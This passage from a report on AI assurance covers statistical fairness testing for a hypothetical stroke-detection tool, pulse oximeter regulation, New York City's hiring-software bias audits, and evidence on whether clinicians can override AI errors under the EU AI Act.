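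More testing would not remove this conflict, because the figures in the table are exact. A dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend, followed the same pattern. As Kaas and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica argued that the program discriminated because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants as low-risk more often. Defenders replied that a given score meant about the same likelihood of reoffending for either race. Both statements can be true if the two groups have different recorded rates of reoffending. An assessor would object that the company has not published its reasons for choosing one measure over the others.

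The choice is easier for the stroke tool than it was for COMPAS. A patient whose stroke is missed can lose brain tissue, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a doctor's time and slightly delays other patients. The hospital can reasonably limit the gap in missed strokes and only report the other gaps. This reasoning would fail if a false positive led to detention or an operation.

### How many patients the evidence takes

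Suppose the hospital wants a test that would notice if the tool found 90% of strokes in one group and only 85% in the other. By convention, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting that gap (its power) and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a gap where none exists. The number of confirmed strokes needed in each group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

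Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sensitivities, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% power. With sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.85, n is about 680.

The figure of 680 includes only people who had the condition. If the tool screened a population in which 1% had it, the researchers would need to test about 68,000 people from each group.

| Sensitivities to tell apart | Confirmed cases per group | People per group at 1% prevalence |
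|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 200 | 20,000 |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | 68,000 |
| 94% and 92% | 2,550 | 255,000 |

The last row shows the gap between men and women in the earlier example, where the tool missed 6% of strokes in men and 8% in women. A hospital that sees 200 strokes a year, half of them in women, would take about 25 years to collect the required cases.

Developers with small test sets often report that they found no significant difference between groups. With 100 confirmed cases per group, a statistical test would detect the difference between finding 90% of strokes in one group and 85% in the other only about one time in five, so an assessor should usually expect this result whether or not the tool is fair. A safety case needs a result that rules out a gap larger than the permitted one. If the permitted gap is five points and the tool really finds 90% of strokes in both groups,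 about 560 cases per group give the developer an 80% chance of ruling out anything larger. If the tool finds 90% in one group and 88% in the other, which is still within the limit, the developer needs about 1,700 cases per group for the same chance.

Sensitivity is easier to measure because it is calculated only from people who have the condition. The developer can ask several hospitals for confirmed stroke cases instead of scanning tens of thousands of healthy people. But a test set with an artificially high share of strokes cannot directly show how often a flag is correct in ordinary use, because this predictive value depends on how common strokes are. The cases must also resemble the patients this hospital treats.

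### Small and overlapping groups

A tool can miss strokes at the same rate in men and women, and in older and younger patients, and still have a higher miss rate for older women. Suppose it misses 8% of strokes in older women and younger men, and 4% in younger women and older men. If the four groups have the same number of strokes, the miss rate is 6% for women, men, older patients and younger patients, so a report that covers sex and age separately would show no gap.

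Checking the combinations takes far more data. Two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups make 40 combinations. If the smallest contains 0.5% of the strokes, the developer would need 136,000 strokes, or 680 years' worth at this hospital, to get 680 from that group. Comparing 40 groups also makes false findings likely. If the comparisons were independent, a perfectly fair tool would still have an 87% chance of showing at least one "significant" gap at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% level by 40 would correct for this, but would raise the number of cases needed per group from 680 to about 1,440.

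Calculation can't solve this problem, so the assessor has to look at how the developer handled it. Leaving out small groups makes the results tidier but hides the patients about whom least is known. A more honest safety case reports the small groups with their uncertainty. If the tool found all ten strokes in a group, the developer should state that a true miss rate of about 25% remains plausible. The hospital can then narrow the claim, have doctors read those patients' scans first regardless of the flag, or accept the uncertainty as a residual risk. It can also look for a mechanism. If the tool depends on an image feature that changes with age, the assessor has a reason to test older patients first rather than searching all 40 groups with equal effort.

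### The "Fair by design" argument

Kaas and colleagues, most of whom work at the University of York or the Alan Turing Institute, argue that statistics alone are not enough to support a fairness claim. Their method, Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance, has the structure of a safety case, with fairness as the top claim. They would accept evidence other than test results. For example, a log of meetings might support the claim that a suitably diverse team designed the system. If understanding how the evidence supports a claim requires specialist knowledge, they want the developer to explain it to a lay reader.

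The method spreads the supporting claims across the system's whole life, from planning the project to updating or withdrawing the system. It divides that life into three phases of four stages each. Kaas and colleagues object to the common practice of assessing fairness only once, between development and deployment, because by then the team can usually address only the symptoms of unfairness rather than its causes.

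Their example is a program that helps clinicians predict whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure, perhaps within six months. It combines the predictions of four machine-learning models.

| Phase | Claims that need support | What happened in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The team was diverse enough to notice who might lose out; the data represent the patients | The developers took records from Bradford, England, and used 42,000 of 476,000 |
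| Development | The developers had good reasons for how they cleaned the data and chose variables, models and measures | They used the 20 most frequently recorded variables, filled gaps with averages from other patients, and used the default measures of a software package |
| Deployment | Clinicians have training and a clear role; someone qualified monitors the program and can start an update | The program was intended for clinical use, so these claims were still to be supported |

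An assessor could learn a lot from the choices in the last column. The developers kept about 9% of the records, so the assessor should first find out whether the patients they dropped differed from those they kept. Filling a gap with an average makes a patient look typical. If one group's records have more gaps, perhaps because its members see a doctor less often, the model learns less about what sets that group apart. Kaas and colleagues say that the fairness case must justify this step, since other ways of filling gaps would have different effects.

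The default measures are also a problem. Accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance. Both describe all the patients together, so neither would reveal that the program worked badly for one group. Kaas and colleagues don't consider popular measures inherently unfair, but they ask for a reason to use them.

They also consider fairness to people other than the patients, which a statistical comparison of patient groups would not measure. Clinicians might have to learn the program in their own time, watch for signs that it is getting worse, and take the blame when it is wrong.

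The method leaves the hardest decisions open. The map of claims requires an "appropriately diverse" team, "appropriate" measures and "appropriate" thresholds for updating, but doesn't specify what would qualify. Kaas and colleagues describe the map as a proof of concept that is not exhaustive. Meeting logs can show that patients attended, but not whether anyone changed the design because of what they said. The paper works through the claims for the diabetes program but doesn't present a completed case or error rates by subgroup, so it shows how to organise an argument for fairness without establishing that the program is fair.

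### The "Justified Evidence Collection" framework

A fairness argument goes out of date as developers retrain and retest a model. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) presents a method intended to keep the argument connected to current evidence. Burr worked on both methods, and this one extends the other's software, so they are not independent endorsements of the approach.

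The method has two stages. During planning, a team of specialists and affected people agrees on the top claim, the context and the supporting claims about the data, the model and how people use it. During development, software collects evidence from documents that many teams already write. These include data cards, which describe where a data set came from and whom it represents, and model cards, which describe a model's intended use and performance. A separate fairness log records each experiment, with the groups compared, the measure, its value and its threshold. An assessor would find the threshold field especially useful, because a blank one shows that nobody decided how large a gap was acceptable.

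Sabuncuoglu and colleagues demonstrate the method on software that labels the tone of financial news as positive, negative or neutral. Investors use such labels, and a program that mislabeled news from poorer countries could steer money away from those countries. The team used a United Nations definition to divide the world into Global South and Global North. They tested FinBERT, a language model trained on financial text, on Indian financial news with 8,987 items of each tone.

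The model was right 57% of the time, compared with a published figure of 88% on its original test data. Guessing would have scored 33%. Yet the team found no significant difference between groups on three standard fairness measures, including equal selection rates and equal error rates. It recorded the drop in accuracy as a performance issue. An assessor might reasonably object that the fairness claim was supposed to rule out a model that performs much worse on Indian news than on the news it was built for. But the two data sets also differ in their labels and mix of stories, so the drop alone doesn't show that the model is unfair to the Global South.

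The team then examined individual errors. The model had classified a report of a 97% collapse in new car registrations as positive with very high confidence. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" did not change the prediction, but removing a sentence with a large sales figure turned it negative. The team concluded that this was a reliability problem, not a fairness problem, and added it to the risk register for others to deal with. This is a sensible way to separate the two, though a test on one report can't establish that place names never affect the prediction.

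Software can fetch the numbers, but people still choose the groups and the measures. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues acknowledge that dividing the groups into South and North is only one possibility, and that writing the argument takes expertise. They also warn about sensitive data, too much information and changing standards of fairness. Another risk of automation is that a claim with a green tick beside it may look settled when the software has only established that somebody filled in the card.

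### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying, usually with a clip that shines light through a fingertip. It need not contain AI, but it is the clearest medical case of a device that passed regulatory review and worked less well for one group of patients.

In 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood tests in the New England Journal of Medicine. They examined oximeter readings between 92% and 96%, which doctors would often find reassuring. At their hospital, blood tests showed a dangerously low oxygen level, below 88%, for 11.7% of those readings in Black patients and 3.6% in white patients. In a second set of patients, from intensive care units at many hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%. Healthcare IT News' *FDA updates guidance on pulse ox devices used in healthcare*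 cites the study as background to the FDA's later revision of its guidance.

The measure is the share of reassuring readings that were wrong. This is a form of predictive value, so it depends on how common low oxygen was in each group as well as on the device. But the device was already under suspicion. Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines* summarises a commentary by Michael Lipnick and colleagues, who note that the first reports of poorer performance in people with darker skin are nearly 40 years old. Researchers could confirm the problem in ordinary hospital records because the blood test is a reference that does not depend on skin colour, but the stroke tool has no equally convenient reference.

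The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance of March 2013 had recommended testing oximeters on at least ten healthy volunteers, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, should have dark skin. It judged accuracy by a single figure for all of them, the root-mean-square error, which for a finger clip should not exceed three percentage points. Suppose the error was two points for eight volunteers and five points for the two with dark skin. The combined figure would be

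√[(8 × 2² + 2 × 5²) / 10] = 2.9

and the device would pass. The guidance made sure that the affected group was present in the test but let the average conceal its results.

The recommendation was also voluntary. Sleep Review reports that researchers led by a team at Johns Hopkins searched the FDA's public summaries of cleared oximeters for 17 terms about race, ethnicity or skin colour. At least one of these terms appeared in 4.1% of the summaries from before the guidance and 25% of those since 2016. Some makers may have tested a diverse group without mentioning it, but an assessor with only the summary could not have known.

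In January 2025, FDA proposed new recommendations in its draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), citing concern that skin pigmentation can affect accuracy. FDA expects some existing devices to meet the new criteria unchanged. If their makers supply clinical data showing comparable performance across skin tones and change only the label, it generally intends to review the submission within 30 days. Lipnick and colleagues called the draft a great step forward but warned that it could have unintended negative consequences if it isn't refined.

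The draft will not replace the 2013 guidance until the agency finalises it, and even then it will not be binding. Six years after the Michigan study, makers can still follow the 2013 recommendations. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency put finalising the draft on its second-tier list for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. That list covers documents the agency will publish if resources permit.

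### New York City's bias audits of hiring software

New York City took a different approach in hiring, a field where nobody writes safety cases. Local Law 144, which the city enacted in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The employer hires the auditor, who must not have helped develop, distribute or use the tool and must not have a direct financial interest in its use, according to JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*.

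The city also chose the groups and the measure. The rule issued by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, DCWP (2023), requires selection rates for the categories of race, ethnicity and sex that employers already report to the federal government. From these the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 men and 40 women advance. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an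 employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing it.

The ratio is a version of equal selection rates and has the same limits. It doesn't show whether the tool rejected qualified people. Employers may also pool their data with others that use the same tool, which can hide a disparity. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data, obscuring differences between positions and even employers. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women at one company, and the reverse at another. Each company has an impact ratio of 0.5, but the pooled ratio is 1.

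Missing data can have a similar effect. If 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women advance, the ratio is 0.84. But if another 40 applicants did not state their sex, and all were women, 10 of whom advanced, the true ratio would be 0.74. Gerchick and colleagues analysed 116 audits and found that, allowing for such applicants, the tools could often be breaking the four-fifths rule. The rule also lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

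For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so other sectors may differ.

Nobody can tell how many of the employers with missing audits broke the law, because the law applies only if an employer relies solely on the hiring tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The study calls this situation "null compliance",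 because a missing audit doesn't show whether an employer complied.

The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, although auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail the four-fifths rule. Some auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad ratio could help a federal agency or a rejected applicant build a discrimination case, which could cost an employer much more than the city's fine of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* found what we would expect if employers hid bad results, but it cannot prove that they did. The reports also omitted 20% of the ratios under the 2% rule for small groups, mostly ratios for Indigenous groups.

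Even a conscientious auditor has little guidance and limited access to the software. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their software, and neither they nor their auditors usually have access to its inner workings or training data.

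The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, published in December 2025. The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It found one case of non-compliance in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

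The department agreed to carry out most of the recommendations. Since then it has gained a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities. Better enforcement would produce more audits, but it would not change what they measure, how they treat small groups or who decides whether a tool needs one.

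### Fairness inside the safety case or beside it

Some engineers would put fairness in the safety case, as Habli and colleagues do with their claim that benefits and risks should be equitable across everyone affected. The argument is strong for medical devices, because a gap in performance between groups often causes physical harm. If an oximeter fails to detect low oxygen in Black patients, it is unsafe for them, and a safety case that reports only average performance is wrong about their risk. Including fairness in the safety case also means that an assessor with some power reviews the claim. A notified body can refuse to certify an unsafe device, whereas many providers of hiring software in the EU will assess themselves.

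Presenting the fairness and safety claims in one document also helps when the two conflict. A developer could close the stroke tool's gap by making it worse for men, so that it missed 8% of strokes in both sexes. A separate fairness case would improve, though nobody would be better off. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues note that improving fairness can reduce accuracy, and an assessor who sees both claims together is more likely to notice the lost accuracy.

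The first argument for separating fairness from the safety case is that unfairness can cause harms other than injury. A rejected job applicant has lost something important, but no hazard analysis would list that loss, and safety engineers have no special competence to judge it. Kaas and colleagues make fairness the top claim of its own assurance case, which leaves room to consider matters such as who took part in the design and whether clinicians carry an unfair share of the blame. Sabuncuoglu and colleagues want to move assurance cases away from compliance and towards reflection, and to involve the people affected, but people may be less candid in a document that a regulator will use to approve or refuse a product.

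Auditing fairness separately also keeps it from getting too little attention. In a large safety case, fairness may be reduced to one branch with a single table of error rates, and a reader may take approval of the whole case as proof that the system is fair in every sense. However, Local Law 144 shows that a separate audit achieves little if the regulated company decides whether the law applies and no audit result can bar the tool from use.

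The two positions are compatible if the developer sorts claims by the harm they concern. A difference between patient groups in how often the tool misses strokes belongs in its safety case, with a threshold and the same scrutiny as any other hazard. Questions about whether the hospital consulted the right patients, or gave its doctors unpaid monitoring work, fit better in a fairness case with its own assessor. Both cases should use the same error rates for the same version of the tool, and each should state which harms it leaves to the other, so that no harm is missed by both.

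## Checking a claim that people can override the system

The stroke tool's third sub-claim is that the doctor can override it. A checkable version might read: "When the tool fails to flag a stroke, the doctor on duty finds it and starts treatment in time in at least three cases out of four, by day and by night." The hospital would also have to define "in time".

### The five steps of an override

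To override the tool, the doctor has to complete five steps. The chances in the table are fictional.

| Step | What the doctor must do when the tool misses a stroke | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | See something abnormal on a scan with no flag | 0.90 |
| Understand | Recognise it as a fresh stroke and not, say, an old injury | 0.80 |
| Decide | Trust this reading over the tool's silence | 0.90 |
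| Have the means and authority | Be able to call the stroke team without asking permission | 1.00 |
| Act in time | Start treatment while it can still help | 0.95 |

Each figure is the chance of completing that step after completing all the earlier ones. An inspection has shown that every doctor on the rota can call the stroke team, so the fourth figure is 1 and drops out of the calculation:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.62

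The doctor rescues about 62% of the patients whose strokes the tool misses, and the other 38% come to harm. The doctor therefore reduces harmful failures by a factor of about 2.6 (1/0.38). If the tool misses 12 strokes a year, four or five patients still get treatment too late. The claim that the doctor rescues three in four of these patients is false, although no single step looks bad.

The distance sensor on the crane reduced dangerous errors by a factor of 1,000. To reduce them by even a factor of 10, the doctor would need to succeed about 97.4% of the time at each of the four uncertain steps. Perfecting one step doesn't help much. If the doctor noticed every abnormality, for example, the factor would rise only from 2.6 to 3.2.

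Multiplying the figures is valid only if each is conditional on the steps before it and all come from the same circumstances. A developer may instead take each figure from a different study, or average each over all shifts. Suppose that half of the missed strokes occur at night, when tired doctors do worse at every step. Their chances of success at the four steps are 0.98, 0.92, 0.98 and 0.99 by day, and 0.82, 0.68, 0.82 and 0.91 by night. The averages match the figures in the table, but doctors would catch 87% of the missed strokes by day and only 42% by night.

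The doctor's errors may also depend on the tool's, as in the crane example, where dust blinded the sensor. A stroke the tool misses is probably fainter than most, so the doctor is more likely to miss it too. If doctors notice 90% of strokes in general but only 50% of those the tool misses, the overall success rate falls to 34% and the factor to 1.5.

Finally, rare faults make people less alert. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 finding that people who monitor automation become less vigilant over time, and a 1999 experiment in which flight crews cross-checked less when automation was present. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a psychology paper titled "Rare items often missed in visual searches". If six doctors share the 12 missed strokes, each encounters one about every six months. Improving the tool would make these encounters rarer, and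 could lower the first figure in the table even if the doctors' training and workload stayed the same.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build the measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

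- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

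These requirements roughly follow the steps of an override but omit acting in time. They also contain no numbers, so the provider of the stroke tool doesn't have to show that doctors catch any particular share of its errors.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the clause on automation bias is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but it only obliges providers to enable awareness of the bias and obliges no one to prevent it. The duty falls on the provider, but the bias arises at the deployer, partly for organisational reasons the provider does not control. Article 26 separately requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. The maker of the stroke tool could meet its duty by putting a warning in the manual, while the hospital left one trained but exhausted doctor in charge of every scan at night. Laux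 and Ruschemeier add that enforcement is difficult, because proving that bias distorted a decision requires knowing what the right decision was.

Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads Article 14 as requiring that a person actually be able to override the system. Regulators can observe only procedure, such as whether the hospital assigned and trained someone, which Bauer considers a poor proxy for that ability. The distinction between capability and procedure is sound, although Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the problem.

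### Checklist or experiment

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two methods, a checklist and an experiment. With the checklist, an auditor checks items drawn from Article 14, for example that the overseer has had adequate training, knows that people tend to trust the system too much, and has a stop button. In the experiment, overseers monitor the system for a set period while researchers record whether they detect its errors, intervene when necessary and override it correctly.

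A checklist is cheap, and any auditor can use it. But nobody can write a complete one, because the list of factors that might matter, from the overseer's skills to the length of a shift, is open-ended. A hospital could also tick every item while its doctors kept missing strokes. An experiment directly measures whether doctors miss strokes, but it takes money and expertise in studying human behaviour. The result may not apply to another hospital, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes.

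Checklists are still the usual approach. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turn Articles 9 to 15 into a list of requirements and guiding questions for hiring software. They developed it with an Italian bank and leave quantitative evaluation to future work. Such a list can help a developer collect evidence and spot gaps, but it can't show whether recruiters would notice that the software had wrongly rejected someone.

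Langer and colleagues suggest adding an experiment when the checklist gives unclear results. That seems wrong for a safety case, because a checklist can give a clear result that is mistaken. The decision should depend on how much the argument relies on the overseer. If the stroke tool would be safe enough even if doctors caught none of its errors, a checklist is sufficient. If the safety case depends on doctors catching nine out of 12 missed strokes, the developer should show by experiment that they do. The assessor can also divide the work by step, using inspection for means and authority and an experiment for the other four.

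### An experiment for the stroke tool

The researchers could take past scans with confirmed strokes that the tool missed, mix them with scans of patients who had no stroke, and ask doctors to read them all with the tool's output on screen. The doctors would know that the tool makes errors, but not how many or on which scans. For each scan, the researchers would record the doctor's decision and how long the doctor took to make it.

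Among the scans without a flag, the hit rate is the share of strokes that the doctor finds, and the false-alarm rate is the share of stroke-free scans that the doctor calls a stroke. The assessor needs both, because a doctor who called every scan a stroke would have a perfect hit rate. Signal-detection theory, which Langer and Baum applied to human oversight in an earlier paper, combines the two rates into one measure of how well someone tells strokes from other scans:

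d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A doctor who guesses has a d′ of 0. The results might look like this:

| Condition | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scans, no tool | 92% | 5% | 3.05 |
| Tool present but silent, day shift | 80% | 2% | 2.90 |
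| Tool present but silent, end of a night shift | 70% | 5% | 2.17 |

On the day shift, the doctors can tell strokes from other scans almost as well as they can without the tool, but they become more reluctant to diagnose a stroke when the tool flags nothing. The hospital might correct this by changing the display or the instructions. At the end of the night shift, the doctors are less able to tell strokes from other scans, and the remedy is more likely to be shorter shifts or more staff. A study that reported only hit rates would not distinguish these two problems.

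The number of planted errors needed depends on the claim. Suppose doctors catch 85% of them and the hospital wants to show that they catch more than 75%. With independent readings, about 100 planted strokes would give it an 80% chance of showing this with 95% confidence. But a careless doctor will miss several, so readings by the same doctor are correlated. If that correlation is 0.1, the study needs about 200 readings of planted strokes, for example 20 doctors with ten each. Two doctors with 100 each would provide only as much information as 18 independent readings. Using the same ten scans for every doctor would cause a similar problem, so the researchers should vary the scans too.

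Making the test realistic is harder. If a hospital scans 2,000 adults a year and 12 strokes are missed, that is six in every 1,000 scans. At that rate, each doctor would have to read nearly 1,700 scans to see ten planted strokes. If one scan in ten contains a planted stroke, 100 scans are enough, but the doctors will soon learn to be suspicious, so an assessor should treat their hit rate as optimistic.

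Airports deal with this by planting tests in live work. Software adds an image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. A hospital could add old scans to the queue, as long as the system identified them as tests before anyone called the stroke team. Reading them would take doctors' time away from real patients, so the hospital would have to limit how many it added.

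An assessor should ask for a study of doctors who work at this hospital, on ordinary shifts that include nights, with the usual interruptions. The doctors should have used the tool long enough to form habits, and someone should have fixed the pass mark before the study began. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. These records show how often the AI turned a right answer into a wrong one, and how often it did the reverse. But a doctor who has to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may think more carefully than usual, so a separate comparison with doctors working without the tool is also useful.

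### What experiments on automation bias have found

Bauer cites a crossover study in which 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, at least 14 days apart, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The researchers randomised which came first. Accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. In 132 (45.5%) of the 290 mistakes that clinicians made with the AI, the AI was wrong and the clinician was right when reading the scan without it.

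The study's detailed results also give an override rate. The AI was wrong in about 9.1% of the 8,000 readings, and the clinicians still reached the right answer in about two-thirds of those. Their total error rate with the AI was 3.6%, about 2.5 times lower than if they had accepted every AI diagnosis. This factor is very close to the one in the stroke example.

The 45.5% probably overstates the AI's influence, because people don't always give the same answer twice. In 0.8% of readings, clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one despite a wrong AI diagnosis, about half as often as they changed a right answer to a wrong one. But the AI misled clinicians most when its stated confidence was low, even though the researchers had warned them not to rely on it then. All 20 clinicians interviewed denied that it had misled them. An assessor should therefore give little weight to a survey in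 which doctors say they would notice the tool's mistakes.

Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The review warns against applying these results directly to practice, since the AI was simulated.

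Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations, and those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the other half after adjustment. A training certificate is therefore weak evidence of effective oversight, although the trial had no untrained group and so can't show whether the course helped.

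Explanations do not reliably help either. In a 2024 study announced by RSNA, a radiology society, doctors gave the right diagnosis only 23.6% of the time when the AI was wrong and its explanation pointed to part of the image, and 26.1% of the time when the explanation was more general. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which systematically biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, and by about nine when the models also gave explanations.

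Some design changes do seem to help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors reviewed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light that rated each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. The traffic light averaged the ratings of three other language models, so it could fail on the cases that all the models find hard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra work. If doctors have to fill in a form to override the stroke tool, they may correct fewer of its errors.

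Another idea is to withhold outputs that are likely to mislead. The knee researchers estimated that hiding the AI's diagnosis on 16 of the 200 scans would have cut the misleading cases by 41.7% and the helpful corrections by only 3.2%. They calculated this from the existing readings and did not test it on clinicians. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the AI. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explores a similar approach for models that are less accurate for some groups of patients. The stroke tool would need a different version because its most dangerous output is silence. To withhold a result, it would have to display "not assessed" beside the scan.

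Most of these experiments test whether people follow bad advice, which is called an error of commission. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges that it covers only this kind of error. The doctor who overlooks a stroke because no flag appeared makes an error of omission. Even the experiment closest to the stroke tool mostly tests errors of commission. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, and half of the scans contained a false alarm.

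The best evidence that doctors can catch omissions comes from emergency brain scans. In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study at several centres, the AI missed 45 bleeds in the brain and radiologists found every one. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with radiologists missing up to about one in 15 such bleeds. But the AI raised a false alarm on 12.65% of scans without a bleed, which gave the radiologists good reason to keep reading carefully, and they might check a more accurate tool less closely.

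Distrust can also cause problems. Only two of the 65 radiologists in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* said they trusted the AI when it conflicted with their first impression, and about a third thought the time they spent on false alarms outweighed its benefits. Such doctors will override many wrong outputs but may also dismiss correct ones, so an experiment for the stroke tool should measure how often doctors do each.

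Across these studies, people overcame between about a fifth and all of the wrong AI outputs, depending on the task, the readers and how often the AI was wrong. The effect of time pressure is unclear, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). So a developer can't simply copy a figure from the literature into the safety case.

### Human error in nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers have estimated how reliable operators are for decades. In a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set out the best-known method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The analyst divides a task into steps, gives each a standard probability of error, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress, experience and the quality of the instructions.

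The method depends heavily on how much time the operators have. The handbook's standard estimate is that a control-room crew has a 10% chance of failing to diagnose a fault within 10 minutes, a 1% chance within 20 minutes and a 0.1% chance within 30. Many reactor designs therefore rely on automatic systems rather than operators for the first 30 minutes after a fault.

The method also accounts for dependence, meaning that if one person fails, a second who works closely with the first is more likely to fail too. For "high" dependence, the handbook replaces the second person's usual error probability N with (1 + N)/2. Suppose the hospital adds a second doctor to check unflagged scans, and each doctor alone would overlook 10% of the strokes the system missed. If the doctors worked independently, 1% of those strokes would get past both. If the second doctor can see the first one's opinion and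 dependence is high, the second overlooks 55% of the strokes the first overlooked. Then 5.5% get past both, so adding the second doctor cuts the misses roughly by half instead of by a factor of ten.

The handbook's probabilities rest largely on expert judgement, and analysts who apply the same method to the same task can reach different answers. The diagnosis figures also describe trained crews responding to alarms, whereas no alarm sounds when the stroke tool misses a stroke. An assessor should therefore use the method's structure but not its probabilities.

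### Takeover tests for cars

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that can keep their lane on a motorway without the driver's attention. When the system reaches its limits, it signals the driver to take over. The regulation requires the car to cope if the driver doesn't respond in time.

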